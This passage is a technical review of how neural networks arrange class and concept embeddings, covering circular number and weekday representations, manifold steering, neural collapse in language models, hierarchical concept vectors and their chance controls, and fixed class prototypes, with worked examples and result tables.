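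The amount of text could explain much of the gap between the books and Mistral. In simulations, the score for degree 1 reached Mistral's level with roughly 32 to 64 times as many words. But quantity alone is not enough. In the 17-million-word Wikipedia extract, co-occurrence had almost no relation to distance in the sky because most of the words appeared in other senses.

Angular distance also leaves much of Mistral's arrangement unexplained. Averaging the similarities within 10-degree bands accounted for only 49% of their variation. Most groups of words have no obvious symmetry, and this theory makes no prediction for them.

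### Addition on a circle of 97 numbers

Relations between classes can also come from the task. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97, so that 50 plus 60 gives 13. The number embeddings and the classifier's weights each formed a circle in a plane. Neural collapse would predict a regular simplex in 96 dimensions, because the 97 possible answers are classes of equal size.

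The numbers need not appear on the circle in their usual order. Multiplying every number by the same factor leaves all the sums correct, so the circle can run 0, 5, 10, 15 and so on instead of 0, 1, 2, 3. There are 48 such orders, not counting mirror images, and all of them work equally well for the task.

Tan and colleagues explain the choice of a circle as a trade-off. A simplex separates the answers better, but weight decay penalises it more because it uses more dimensions. They measure this penalty by the sum of the weight matrix's singular values, which is 13.9 for the circle and 96.5 for the simplex if all weight vectors have length 1. At temperature 1, the circle's classification loss is about 0.236 higher. The circle therefore has the lower total loss when the penalty's coefficient exceeds $0.236/82.6\approx0.0029$.

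With the lengths and temperature in this example, the correct answer gets a probability of only 2–3% in either arrangement, while the real trained network answers correctly. The trade-off also does not depend on addition, so it would favour a circle for 97 unrelated classes too. It can explain a preference for few dimensions, but the order of the numbers has to come from the sums.

For that part, Tan and colleagues start from the observed two-dimensional end state and assume that the network adds the two numbers' embeddings. Two vectors of equal length add up to one that points halfway between them. If the numbers lie on a circle in their usual order, 0 and 10 give the direction of 5, as do 5 and 5. However, 47 and 60 also have the answer 10, and the sum of their embeddings points in exactly the opposite direction. The network's non-linear layer, which the additive model leaves out, must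 therefore help map these opposite directions to the same answer.

### Steering along the curve

Engineers often steer a language model by adding a fixed vector to its embeddings, which moves them in a straight line. If the embeddings lie on a circle, that line cuts through the interior. With seven weekdays on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. It is 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, and 1.22 from the farthest, Saturday. A point on the circle halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday would be 0.45 from each. The straight path passes through a region where no day is close and the embedding gives little indication of which day is meant.

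In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared curved and straight paths through the embedding space of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the embeddings for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's embedding with 50 successive points along the curve or a straight line.

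The most probable answer moved from one day to the next along the curve, but probability jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. Goodfire's shorter account of the experiment, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, shows such answers in an interactive plot.

The comparison is biased towards the curve because the curve runs through the average embeddings of the days in between. In a second experiment that avoids this bias, Wurgaft and colleagues searched, without using the fitted curve, for changes to the embedding that would make the model's answers move through their natural order. The embeddings they found traced nearly the same curve.

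They also compared distances between embeddings with distances between the model's answers, treating each answer as a set of probabilities. The table gives the correlations.

| Concept | Distance along the curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The near-perfect correlations for letters and ages are less impressive than they look. Both are open sequences, so distance along either curve grows with every step, and roughly even spacing is enough to produce a high correlation.

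Curves also occur for quantities that a model has to work out from the text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model tracks the number of characters in the current line. The average embeddings for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisted curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance.

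A linear probe predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the representations of the counts do not lie on a straight line. A linear probe's success is therefore poor evidence that moving along its direction will change the concept cleanly.

Gurnee and colleagues attribute the twists to a limited number of dimensions. Ideally, the vector for each count would be similar to those of neighbouring counts and perpendicular to all others, but this takes many dimensions. Fitting the vectors into only a few produces ripples, in which similarity falls below zero as the counts move apart and then rises again. Their calculation keeps only the leading eigenvectors of a similarity table, as word embeddings do, but the table describes an ideal code for counts rather than co-occurrence in text.

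Replacing the average embedding for the true count with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line. Changing only the six dimensions was enough. Removing the leading dimensions of the curve from an early layer substantially raised the loss only where the next token was a line break. Suppressing a single direction would remove less. For example, on a circle of months, suppressing the direction from October to April would make February and December coincide but leave January and July at opposite ends of a line.

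## Categories in language models, tested against chance

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. At each position in a text, it predicts the next token. The members of a token's class are the contexts that come just before that token, so "The cat sat on the" belongs to the class "mat" whenever "mat" comes next. The embedding of a context is the vector that the last layer computes at the context's final token. The model compares this vector with one weight vector for each token in the vocabulary.

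Such classes break the conditions for a regular simplex. There are usually far more tokens than embedding dimensions, common tokens occur thousands of times as often as rare ones, and one context can belong to several classes. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, give the example of children's stories that open with "Once upon a time", about three quarters of which continue with a comma. The opening has the same embedding whichever token follows, so the comma class shares a point with the classes of the other continuations, which makes full collapse impossible.

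### Partial collapse on children's stories

Wu and Papyan trained small transformers on TinyStories, a set of 2.1 million stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote with a child's vocabulary. The set contains 29,233 different tokens, which have an average of 16,000 contexts each, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000. The researchers used 30 architectures, with 1 to 12 layers and embeddings of 64 to 1,024 dimensions, and varied the number of epochs and the weight decay.

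They then tested whether collapse goes with better predictions among models of the same size. They trained 21 copies of a two-layer model, changing only the order of the training data, and correlated each measure of collapse with the loss on held-out stories.

| Measure | With larger models and more training | $R^2$ with loss, 21 copies | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight clusters | Improves | 0.19 | 0.049 |
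| Class means of equal length | Improves | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Equal angles between class means | Average cosine falls, relative variation rises | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Class means spread evenly over the hypersphere | Improves | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Weights aligned with class means | No consistent change | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Alignment equally good for all classes | Improves | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Agreement with the nearest-mean rule | Improves | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

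The clusters became much tighter, more so with width than with depth, but the weight vectors never lined up with the class means as they do in image classifiers. The result for equal angles is hard to interpret because Wu and Papyan divide the spread of the cosines by their average. That average fell to about 0.001, so the ratio could rise even if the angles did not become less equal.

With seven tests, a stricter threshold of about 0.007 is appropriate, and three of the measures meet it. The correlations don't show that collapse improves predictions, since a lucky data order could improve both. All 21 copies were also small and trained for only one epoch.

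### Which words can follow a context

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) derives the arrangement of contexts from the training text. According to this theory, the arrangement depends mostly on which tokens ever follow each context. Contexts with similar sets of possible next tokens move closer together during training, even if the frequencies of those tokens differ.

This happens because of the softmax. Suppose "the dog" is followed by "barked" 90% of the time and "slept" 10% of the time, and "the puppy" has these frequencies reversed. Neither is ever followed by "braked". The scores of "barked" and "slept" must differ by $\log 9\approx2.2$ to match these frequencies. But "braked" would need a score infinitely far below the others to have a probability of zero, so training keeps widening that gap. The cosine between the two contexts' centred lists of scores is 0.75 when "braked"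 is 5 below the average of the other two words, and 0.98 when it is 20 below.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses the same idea to look for concepts. It starts with a table that has a 1 wherever a token follows a context and a 0 elsewhere, then centres it. The table's principal components correspond to concepts that the model learns, although no single token or context names them. If "the dog" and "the puppy" have the same continuations and "the lorry" continues only with "braked", the centred column for "the lorry" points exactly opposite to the other two, so the leading component separates animals from vehicles.

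The table is available before training, so this is a real prediction of relative position. It is weaker for long passages, because most of them occur only once. The column for such a passage contains a single 1 and is no more informative than an ordinary class label, so any similarity between contexts with different next tokens has to come from the network. Training may also stop long before the gap to the impossible tokens outweighs the frequencies.

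### A vector for "animal"

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) used the tokens' weight vectors to study how a model represents a category that contains other categories. Roeder and colleagues proved that a model's predictions do not determine the angles between these vectors, so the angles have no fixed meaning at first.

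Park and colleagues therefore choose a scale. Write $\gamma(y)$ for the weight vector of token $y$. They subtract the average over the vocabulary and rescale so that the variance is the same in every direction, a step known as whitening:

$$g(y)=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\big(\gamma(y)-\mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big).$$

Applying the inverse change to the context embeddings leaves all predictions unchanged. Whitening is meant to represent concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and the sex of the person it describes, as perpendicular directions.

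A vector $a$ represents "animal" if adding it to a context embedding makes animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of any two animal words, such as "cat" and "dog", or of any two other words. Adding $a$ changes the log odds between tokens $y_1$ and $y_0$ by $a^\top(g(y_1)-g(y_0))$. All animal words must therefore have the same inner product with $a$, and all other words must share a lower value, which becomes zero with a suitable choice of origin.

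Let $m$ be the vector for "mammal". The step $m-a$ has a higher inner product with mammals than with other animals, and zero with everything else, so adding it shifts probability from other animals to mammals. Adding $a$ must not cause this shift, because it must not change the odds between any two animals. With the chosen scale, vectors that don't interfere with each other's concepts are perpendicular, so $a$ is perpendicular to $m-a$.

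For example, the vectors could be $a=(1,0,0)$ for "animal", $m=(1,1,0)$ for "mammal" and $b=(1,0,1)$ for "bird". The step from "animal" to "mammal" is $(0,1,0)$, which is perpendicular to $a$. The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain $a$. The theory thus predicts that the step from a category to its subcategory is perpendicular to the category's vector, and that categories with the same parent have similar vectors. Both predictions depend on the proof's assumption that vectors with the required properties exist.

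### WordNet categories in Gemma

To test the predictions, Park and colleagues took more than 900 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English word senses in a hierarchy. They estimated each category's vector from the average of its words' whitened vectors, giving less weight to directions in which those words differ. Their main model was Google's Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and represents each as a vector with 2,048 dimensions.

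The cosine between a parent category and the step to its child was close to zero throughout the noun hierarchy. The same was true for verbs, and for nouns in LLaMA-3 8B. Without whitening, the cosine was not close to zero.

They also calculated the effect of adding the step from "plant" to "animal" to a context embedding. The log odds of animal words over plant words rose by 5.1 on average, while the log odds between mammals and reptiles changed by an average of only −0.06. The change for mammals and reptiles varied between word pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.2, enough to multiply or divide the odds between two particular words by 3.4. The test used the same words that Park and colleagues had used to estimate the vectors.

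### Right angles by chance

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a December 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the same geometry appears for meaningless categories. The essay applies Park and colleagues' code to five random groups of about a hundred words each. One group includes "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", according to an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. The nonsense groups showed much the same right angles and simplices as the animal categories. The animal categories also showed much the same geometry when random numbers replaced Gemma's trained weight vectors.

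Part of the explanation is that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Take two random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions and rotate the space until the second lies along the first axis. Their cosine is then the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The cosine therefore averages zero and has a typical size of

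$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

| Dimensions | Typical cosine | Typical distance from a right angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 64 | 0.125 | 7.2° |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 1.8° |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 1.3° |

Among 600 random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, there are about 180,000 pairs, and even the largest cosine would be only about 0.1.

This alone does not explain the angle between a parent and the step to its child, because the parent's vector appears in both. But nested word lists supply the rest. Suppose the whitened word vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Let $p$ be the average of a parent category's $N$ words and $c$ the average of any $n$ of them. Then $p^\top p=1/N$ and $c^\top p=1/N$, so

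$$(c-p)^\top p=0.$$

The right angle results no matter which words are in the lists. (The essay illustrates this with made-up categories called "bleggs" and "rubes", but it adds the word vectors instead of averaging them, so its result is not zero.) Park and colleagues give the same derivation in an appendix.

Random groups also almost always form simplices. Park and colleagues call any triangle, tetrahedron or higher-dimensional equivalent a simplex, even if the distances between its points are unequal. Three random points in 2,048 dimensions form a triangle unless they lie on a line. Even equal distances would be weak evidence, because random vectors of length 1 in that space are all about 1.41 apart, give or take 0.02.

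The essay's other example is less convincing. It reports that the vectors for "joy" and "sadness" are nearly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. But the vector for "joy" only has to separate joyful words from all others, and the theory requires every other word, sad or not, to have an inner product of zero with it.

Chance also affects the results on TinyStories. Wu and Papyan judge how even the spread is by the relative variation in log distance. For random directions, this quantity would fall by a factor of four between 64 and 1,024 dimensions, so part of the improvement with width would appear without any learning. The improvement with more training and the correlation among the 21 copies need another explanation.

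### Controls that separate meaning from chance

The ICLR 2025 version of Park and colleagues' paper does not cite the LessWrong essay, but some of its controls are directly relevant to the objection.

One control replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosine moved far from zero, which the paper presents as evidence that the right angles are not a by-product of high dimensions. The result does not support this, because chance alone would also give a value far from zero. If $w$ and $r$ are unrelated, perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between $w-r$ and $r$ is $-1/\sqrt2\approx-0.71$, because $r$ appears in both.

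A second control shuffled the weight vectors among the tokens, which destroys their meaning but keeps the word lists nested. The right angles remained, as the calculation with averages predicts.

Park and colleagues then removed the nesting by estimating each category from its own random 70% of words, so that the parent's sample no longer included all of the child's. The cosine moved to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed close to zero with the original ones. The shuffled result is about what we would expect by chance, because $p^\top p$ rises to $1/(0.7N)$ while $c^\top p$ still averages $1/N$, which gives a cosine between −0.16 and −0.24 if the child has between a quarter and a half of the parent's words. Since the original vectors don't show this shift, the words of a category must share a component in them that different samples recover.

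Held-out words test that shared component more directly. Park and colleagues estimated a category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the remaining 30% onto it, on a scale where 1 is full membership. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. After shuffling, the held-out words also scored close to 0. Held-out words from a nonsense category should score close to 0 as well, because the positions of "toaster" and "penguin" give no information about the position of "jelly".

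Related categories pass a similar test. "Mammal" and "bird" had clearly similar vectors in the trained model, and across WordNet the cosines between category vectors followed the categories' distances in the hierarchy. After shuffling, categories with the same parent became nearly perpendicular, and only pairs in which one category's list contained the other's stayed similar.

These controls support the claim that the model represents categories and their relationships, but they give less support to the idea that the right angle has special significance. If all animal words share one component and mammals share a further, unrelated component, the two will be nearly perpendicular in 2,048 dimensions anyway.

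### Trees from word counts

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers an explanation that does not assume right angles, extending the approach that predicted the circle of months to parts of WordNet with a symmetric tree structure. In word2vec embeddings, the leading principal components separate the large branches of the tree, and later ones separate smaller branches within them. Language models show the same order.

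A four-word example shows why. Suppose the co-occurrence table for "cat", "dog", "car" and "lorry" has $s$ on the diagonal, $p$ for two words in the same group and $q$ for two words in different groups. The pattern $(1,1,-1,-1)$, which separates animals from vehicles, is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $s+p-2q$. The pattern $(1,-1,0,0)$, which separates "cat" from "dog", is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $s-p$. The first eigenvalue is larger whenever $p>q$, meaning that words in the same group appear together more often than words in different groups.

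In this symmetric case, the average of "cat" and "dog" has no component along the pattern that separates them. The step from "animal" to "cat" is therefore exactly perpendicular to "animal", even without whitening. Actual hierarchies are less regular. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* concludes that the hierarchical arrangement is real and robust, but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

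Most of this evidence concerns single tokens. Park and colleagues note that whitening works only at the final layer. Their method also cannot represent "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player, because the name takes more than one token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) addresses both limits by studying multi-token names across the intermediate layers.

### Clusters by task

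Contexts can also be grouped by the task the model has to perform on them. Wu and Varshney (2025), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, trained a six-layer transformer from scratch on 50 artificial tasks, each a small table that assigns an output token to every input token. An instruction, a string of symbols generated by simple grammar rules, specified the task, and each task had about 152 different instructions. Many tasks shared the same inputs, so the model could not identify the task from the input token alone.

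Wu and Varshney took the embedding at the input token, grouped the examples with a standard clustering algorithm, and compared the groups with the true tasks. Agreement rose during training, then levelled off at a high value, and was generally higher in later layers. It stayed almost flat for the raw word embeddings, used as a baseline. Two of their three measures of agreement correct for chance matches.

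The clusters could still have reflected similar wording. To rule this out, Wu and Varshney changed a single word in some instructions and assigned the result to a new task, much as replacing "first" with "second" changes which letter is requested. The model mostly put the altered and original instructions in different clusters, and it put differently worded instructions for the same task together. Task clusters contained smaller clusters for the different kinds of wording. In a variant where some tasks shared input-output pairs, those tasks lay near each other.

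For the first few epochs, the model's answers were almost all wrong even though its loss was falling, and then accuracy rose abruptly. Wu and Varshney suggest that the model learned to recognise the tasks before it learned to solve them. Their measurements fit this order, but they did not test whether preventing the clusters from forming would reduce accuracy.

When it improved the result, the clustering procedure first compressed the embeddings with t-SNE. This could exaggerate how separate the clusters are. A check on the uncompressed embeddings avoids this problem by measuring what share of an unseen example's nearest training examples belong to the same task. This share also increased greatly. The model was far smaller than commercial assistants and had never learned ordinary language, so the results are only indirect evidence about how those assistants represent instructions.

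## Classes assigned to positions before training

Losses built only from inner products don't determine how the arrangement of clusters is rotated, and on a regular simplex they also don't determine which class goes to which corner. An engineer can set both by choosing a point for each class before training and pulling the class's embeddings towards it. Rotating the embeddings away from these points then raises the loss, because the points stay in place.

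### Centres that follow the data

Center loss, a method from face recognition, pulls embeddings towards points that still move during training. Wen, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, introduced it in 2016 by adding a term to cross-entropy:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\|x_i-c_{y_i}\|^2.$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of photo $i$, $c_{y_i}$ is the centre for the person it shows, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. After each batch, every centre moves part of the way towards the average of its person's embeddings in that batch. At the recommended learning rate of 0.5, three photos of a person move the centre three eighths of the way. Cross-entropy is needed to keep different people's embeddings apart, because center loss alone would shrink all embeddings and centres to zero.

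Wen and colleagues trained networks on 700,000 photos of 17,189 people, then used them to classify pairs of new photos as showing the same person or different people. Adding center loss raised accuracy from 97.37% to 99.28%, which removed almost three quarters of the errors. But rotating the embeddings, centers and classifier weights together doesn't change the loss, so a person's cluster can still lie in a different direction in each training run.

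### Pulling an embedding towards a fixed point

Mettes, van der Pol and Snoek (2019), in *Hyperspherical Prototype Networks*, choose every class's point in advance and never move it. They call these points prototypes. If an embedding $z$ is at an angle $\theta$ from its class's prototype $p$, which has length 1, the loss and its gradient are

$$L=(1-\cos\theta)^2,\qquad \nabla_z L=2(1-\cos\theta)\left(\frac{\cos\theta\;z}{\|z\|^2}-\frac{p}{\|z\|}\right).$$

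Take the cat at $(0.8,0.6)$ from the four-point example and assign cats to $(0,1)$. The cosine is 0.6, so the loss is 0.16 and the gradient is $(0.384,-0.512)$. Moving the embedding against the gradient with a step size of 0.5 takes it to $(0.608,0.856)$, and its angle from the prototype falls from 53 to 35 degrees. A second step takes it to $(0.525,0.915)$, 30 degrees away. Progress slows because the pull is roughly proportional to the cube of the angle when the angle is small. (A real network moves its embeddings less directly, by changing weights that all images share.)

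The loss has no term that pushes classes apart. Embeddings of lorry images move away from those of cat images only because the two classes have prototypes in different places. The network assigns a new image to the class whose prototype is at the smallest angle to the image's embedding.

The prototypes should be far apart, so Mettes and colleagues spread them by repeatedly pushing each one away from its nearest neighbour. For 100 classes in 100 dimensions, this method did not produce the regular simplex, in which every pair of prototypes has a cosine of −0.01. The cosines ranged from −0.39 to 0.05.

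A ResNet-32 with these prototypes classified 65.0% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with 64.4% for ordinary cross-entropy. With only 25 dimensions, accuracy was 63.0%. The advantage over cross-entropy was larger when training images were scarce. On 200 bird species with about 30 images each, accuracy was 47.3% with the prototypes and 43.1% with cross-entropy. Prototypes along 100 perpendicular axes gave only 62.1% on CIFAR-100, although the closest pair was slightly farther apart than in the first set, so the smallest distance between prototypes does not explain the difference in accuracy.

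### Classifiers frozen at the corners of a simplex

Training an ordinary classifier pulls each image's embedding towards its class's weight vector, so freezing the weight vectors beforehand also assigns each class a position. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) reports that ResNets with classifier weights frozen at the corners of a simplex were as accurate on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as networks with trained classifiers, and their clusters tightened in the same way. Graf and colleagues likewise found little difference in accuracy.

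*Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022) applies the frozen simplex to classes of unequal size. If the weight vectors were trained instead, those of rare classes would move closer together.

A simplex with an arbitrary orientation may be far from where the initial weights put the clusters. In *Guiding Neural Collapse*, Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024) aim to speed up training by resetting the classifier at every step to the simplex nearest the current embeddings. This fixes the shape in advance, but the directions again depend on the training run.

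### Prototypes added to SupCon batches

SupCon has no classifier to freeze. In *Engineering the Neural Collapse Geometry of Supervised-Contrastive Loss*, Gill, Vakilian and Thrampoulidis (2023) instead add several copies of each class's fixed prototype to every batch, treating them as embeddings of extra images. The loss then pulls the embeddings of the class's real images toward that prototype.

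They tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using batches of 2,048 images and reducing five of the ten classes to a tenth or a hundredth of their size. They scaled the Gram matrices of the class means and the prototypes to the same overall size and measured the distance between them.

Without prototypes, the class means did not reach a simplex. Adding ten prototype copies per class, about 5% of the enlarged batch, brought them much closer. With 50 copies, about 20% of the batch, the match was nearly perfect at both levels of imbalance. Extra copies add almost no computation, because the similarity to each distinct prototype only has to be computed once. For ten classes, this adds about 1% to the number of similarities in a batch.

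When prototypes far outnumber images, the loss approaches

$$L=-\sum_i\left[\log\frac{\exp(w_{y_i}^\top h_i)}{\sum_c\exp(w_c^\top h_i)}+w_{y_i}^\top h_i\right],$$

where $h_i$ is an image's embedding, $w_c$ is the prototype of class $c$, and the temperature is left out for simplicity. This is cross-entropy with a frozen classifier, plus an additional pull towards the correct prototype. Gill and colleagues prove that if the prototypes form a regular simplex and embeddings are free points, every embedding ends up exactly at its prototype.

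Gill and colleagues also used this limiting loss with two other arrangements. One set larger angles between the rare classes, and the other gave all five common classes the same prototype. In heat maps, the learned Gram matrices clearly changed to resemble the chosen ones, but they give no numerical distances for these cases and did not test whether the arrangements improve accuracy.

Learned embeddings cannot exactly match unevenly spaced prototypes, because close neighbours push an embedding past its own prototype. Suppose the cat and dog prototypes are 60 degrees apart on a circle, with the lorry prototype opposite the midpoint between them. At temperature 1, the limiting loss is lowest when cat embeddings lie 9 degrees past their prototype, away from the dogs. At 0.1, the temperature in the batch experiments, the overshoot is only 0.3 degrees. At low temperature, the learned Gram matrix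 should therefore closely match most chosen Gram matrices, unless two different prototypes nearly coincide.

### Learned prototypes compared with frozen ones

Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, fix the shape of the arrangement but let training choose the positions. They scale both the embeddings and the classifier's weight vectors to length 1, so that the network can lower its loss only by changing angles. They also compare each class's weight vector with all the images in a batch, instead of comparing each image with all the weight vectors. Their most successful loss for transfer to other datasets, NONL, is

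$$L=-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{\exp(w_{y_i}^\top u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j:\,y_j\ne y_i}\exp(w_{y_i}^\top u_j/\tau)},$$

where $u_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $M$ is the batch size. Only images of other classes appear in the denominator, so the loss never pushes an image away from its own class's weight vector. A second loss, NTCE, keeps all images in the denominator.

Koromilas and colleagues prove that, when classes are balanced and points are free, both losses are lowest at a regular simplex, up to rotation and reordering of the classes.

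Koromilas and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives some of the results. "Scaled cross-entropy" is an older loss that scales embeddings and weights to length 1 but still compares each image with all the weight vectors. For the transfer column, the researchers froze each network and fitted new classifiers for eight other datasets. The last column is for a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest.

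| Loss | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Transfer, average | Unequal CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.1% | 75.4% | 67.0% | 70.2% |
| Frozen simplex | 72.1% | 75.4% | 54.6% | 71.3% |
| Scaled cross-entropy | 72.4% | 76.4% | 68.7% | 74.3% |
| NTCE | 72.9% | 76.7% | 68.3% | 77.3% |
| NONL | 73.6% | 76.5% | 70.7% | 76.3% |

On ImageNet, scaling alone accounts for most of the improvement. About 40% of NONL's transfer gain over cross-entropy comes from a single dataset of car models. Both new losses need large batches to work well.

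Koromilas and colleagues argue that networks closer to neural collapse transfer better, but the frozen simplex is a counterexample. On CIFAR-100, its class means spread over about 95 of the 99 dimensions a simplex occupies, compared with 57 for cross-entropy, yet it transferred worst, by more than 12 points.

The frozen network's embeddings also stayed far from their assigned directions. On CIFAR-10, the average squared distance between an embedding and its weight vector was 0.58, or about 45 degrees for vectors of length 1. A standard ResNet cannot output negative numbers, but a randomly oriented corner has negative values in about half its coordinates. The closest direction such a network can reach is therefore about 45 degrees away, which may explain the distance. An engineer who assigns positions should check that the final layer can produce them.

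Koromilas and colleagues also use the term "fixed prototypes" for class means, but they compute these after SupCon training, so the positions are not chosen in advance. As a classifier, these means were as accurate as a linear probe on three datasets and two points better on the ImageNet subset.

### Regions reserved for later tasks

In continual learning, a network learns new classes in a series of tasks and can keep only a few examples from earlier ones. SupCon cannot arrange all the classes well because they never appear together in training. *Global Pre-fixing, Local Adjusting* (Tang, Wang and Chen, 2025) reserves a region of the unit hypersphere for each task before training starts. The centres of the regions form a regular simplex, so the method normally needs the number of tasks in advance, but not which classes they contain.

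During each task, one added term pulls the average embedding towards the region's centre, and another penalises pairs of classes that move too far apart. A third keeps the embeddings of stored examples near their previous positions. With five tasks, the centres are 104.5 degrees apart, and each region can extend 52 degrees from its centre without overlapping another. Two classes in the same region can therefore be at most 104.5 degrees apart, whereas SupCon would place them 180 degrees apart.

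Tang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and stored 200 images. Adding their full method to Co2L, an existing SupCon-based method, raised its accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6%. Adding only the reserved regions gave 67.3%, and adding only the term for stored examples gave 67.9%, so at least half of the improvement depends on preventing old embeddings from drifting.

Accuracy rose only from 13.9% to 14.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with a rise from 27.7% to 32.5% on CIFAR-100. Tang and colleagues attribute the small gain on Tiny-ImageNet to crowding, because each region had to hold 20 classes, many of them hard to tell apart. But the number of classes per region cannot explain the difference, because the CIFAR-100 regions also held 20 each. The largest angle at which all 20 classes can be equally far apart is similar too, about 65 degrees for Tiny-ImageNet and 70 for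 CIFAR-100.

### Which class gets which point

The vertices of a regular simplex are all equally far apart, so swapping the points assigned to cats and lorries leaves every distance between classes unchanged. The assignment then matters only for locating a class later. If the points are unevenly spaced, the assignment also determines which classes are neighbours.

Mettes and colleagues tested this by placing class prototypes closer together when the class names had similar word embeddings. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100.

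| Dimensions | Spread out without regard to meaning | Arranged by word similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5% | 11.5% |
| 5 | 28.7% | 37.0% |
| 10 | 51.1% | 57.0% |
| 25 | 63.0% | 64.0% |
| 100 | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| 200 | 63.7% | 64.7% |

When an embedding space has too few dimensions to keep all classes far apart, it helps to place classes that look alike close together. With 100 or more dimensions, the effect is small and inconsistent. Vock and colleagues likewise found no benefit from placing related CIFAR-100 classes together in a ResNet-50.

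Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, although mistaking a cat for a dog is usually less serious than mistaking it for a lorry. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) measures the severity of a mistake by the height, in a tree of categories, of the smallest category that contains both the true and the predicted class.

*Inducing Neural Collapse to a Fixed Hierarchy-Aware Frame for Reducing Mistake Severity* (Liang and Davis, 2023) freezes the classifier's weight vectors with smaller angles between related classes. *Hier-COS* (Sani and Anand, 2025) gives every category in the class tree its own axis, perpendicular to all the others. A cat's embedding should then have components only along the axes for "cat" and the categories above it, such as "animal". If a cat's embedding has equal "animal" and "cat" components and no others, and the embeddings of a dog and a lorry follow the same pattern, its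 cosine similarity is 0.5 with the dog's and 0 with the lorry's.

Sani and Anand compared these methods on CIFAR-100, photographs of species from iNaturalist, and images of aircraft models. The table gives accuracy, followed by the average severity of mistakes. It includes an earlier method by Barz and Denzler that also fixes class vectors according to a hierarchy. Sani and Anand took the figures for that method from previous work.

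| Method | CIFAR-100 | iNaturalist | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.8%; 2.33 | 70.9%; 2.23 | 79.6%; 2.09 |
| Barz and Denzler | 68.3%; 2.36 | 37.4%; 1.99 | not tested |
| Smaller angles for related classes | 77.5%; 2.24 | 71.1%; 2.05 | 80.6%; 2.00 |
| One axis per category | 77.8%; 2.21 | 71.2%; 2.06 | 81.8%; 2.09 |

Both newer methods slightly reduce the severity of mistakes on CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist, with almost no change in accuracy. The low severity for Barz and Denzler on iNaturalist is misleading, because their network was wrong more than twice as often as the others. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found that some hierarchical methods improve the severity score by adding mild mistakes, which lower the average. If correct answers count as zero, the average severity over all iNaturalist images is 1.24 for Barz and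 Denzler and 0.65 for cross-entropy.

Hierarchical placement has a much larger effect on the network's other guesses. On CIFAR-100, the average severity of the five highest-ranked classes falls from 2.25 with cross-entropy to 1.12 with smaller angles for related classes and 1.09 with one axis per category. A similar reduction is possible without assigned positions. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* uses the same kind of tree to correct the predicted probabilities after training. Combined with a hierarchical loss, this correction gives an average severity of 1.11 at 77.6% accuracy.

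### Complete labels and shared directions

Assigning a point to every class requires a complete list of classes and a label for every training image. A ten-class simplex in nine dimensions has no free corner for an eleventh class, so adding one later means moving the others or accepting uneven distances. Reserving regions for later classes postpones this problem but requires an estimate of how much space they will need. Fixing the positions of only a few concepts and letting training determine the rest requires fewer labels.

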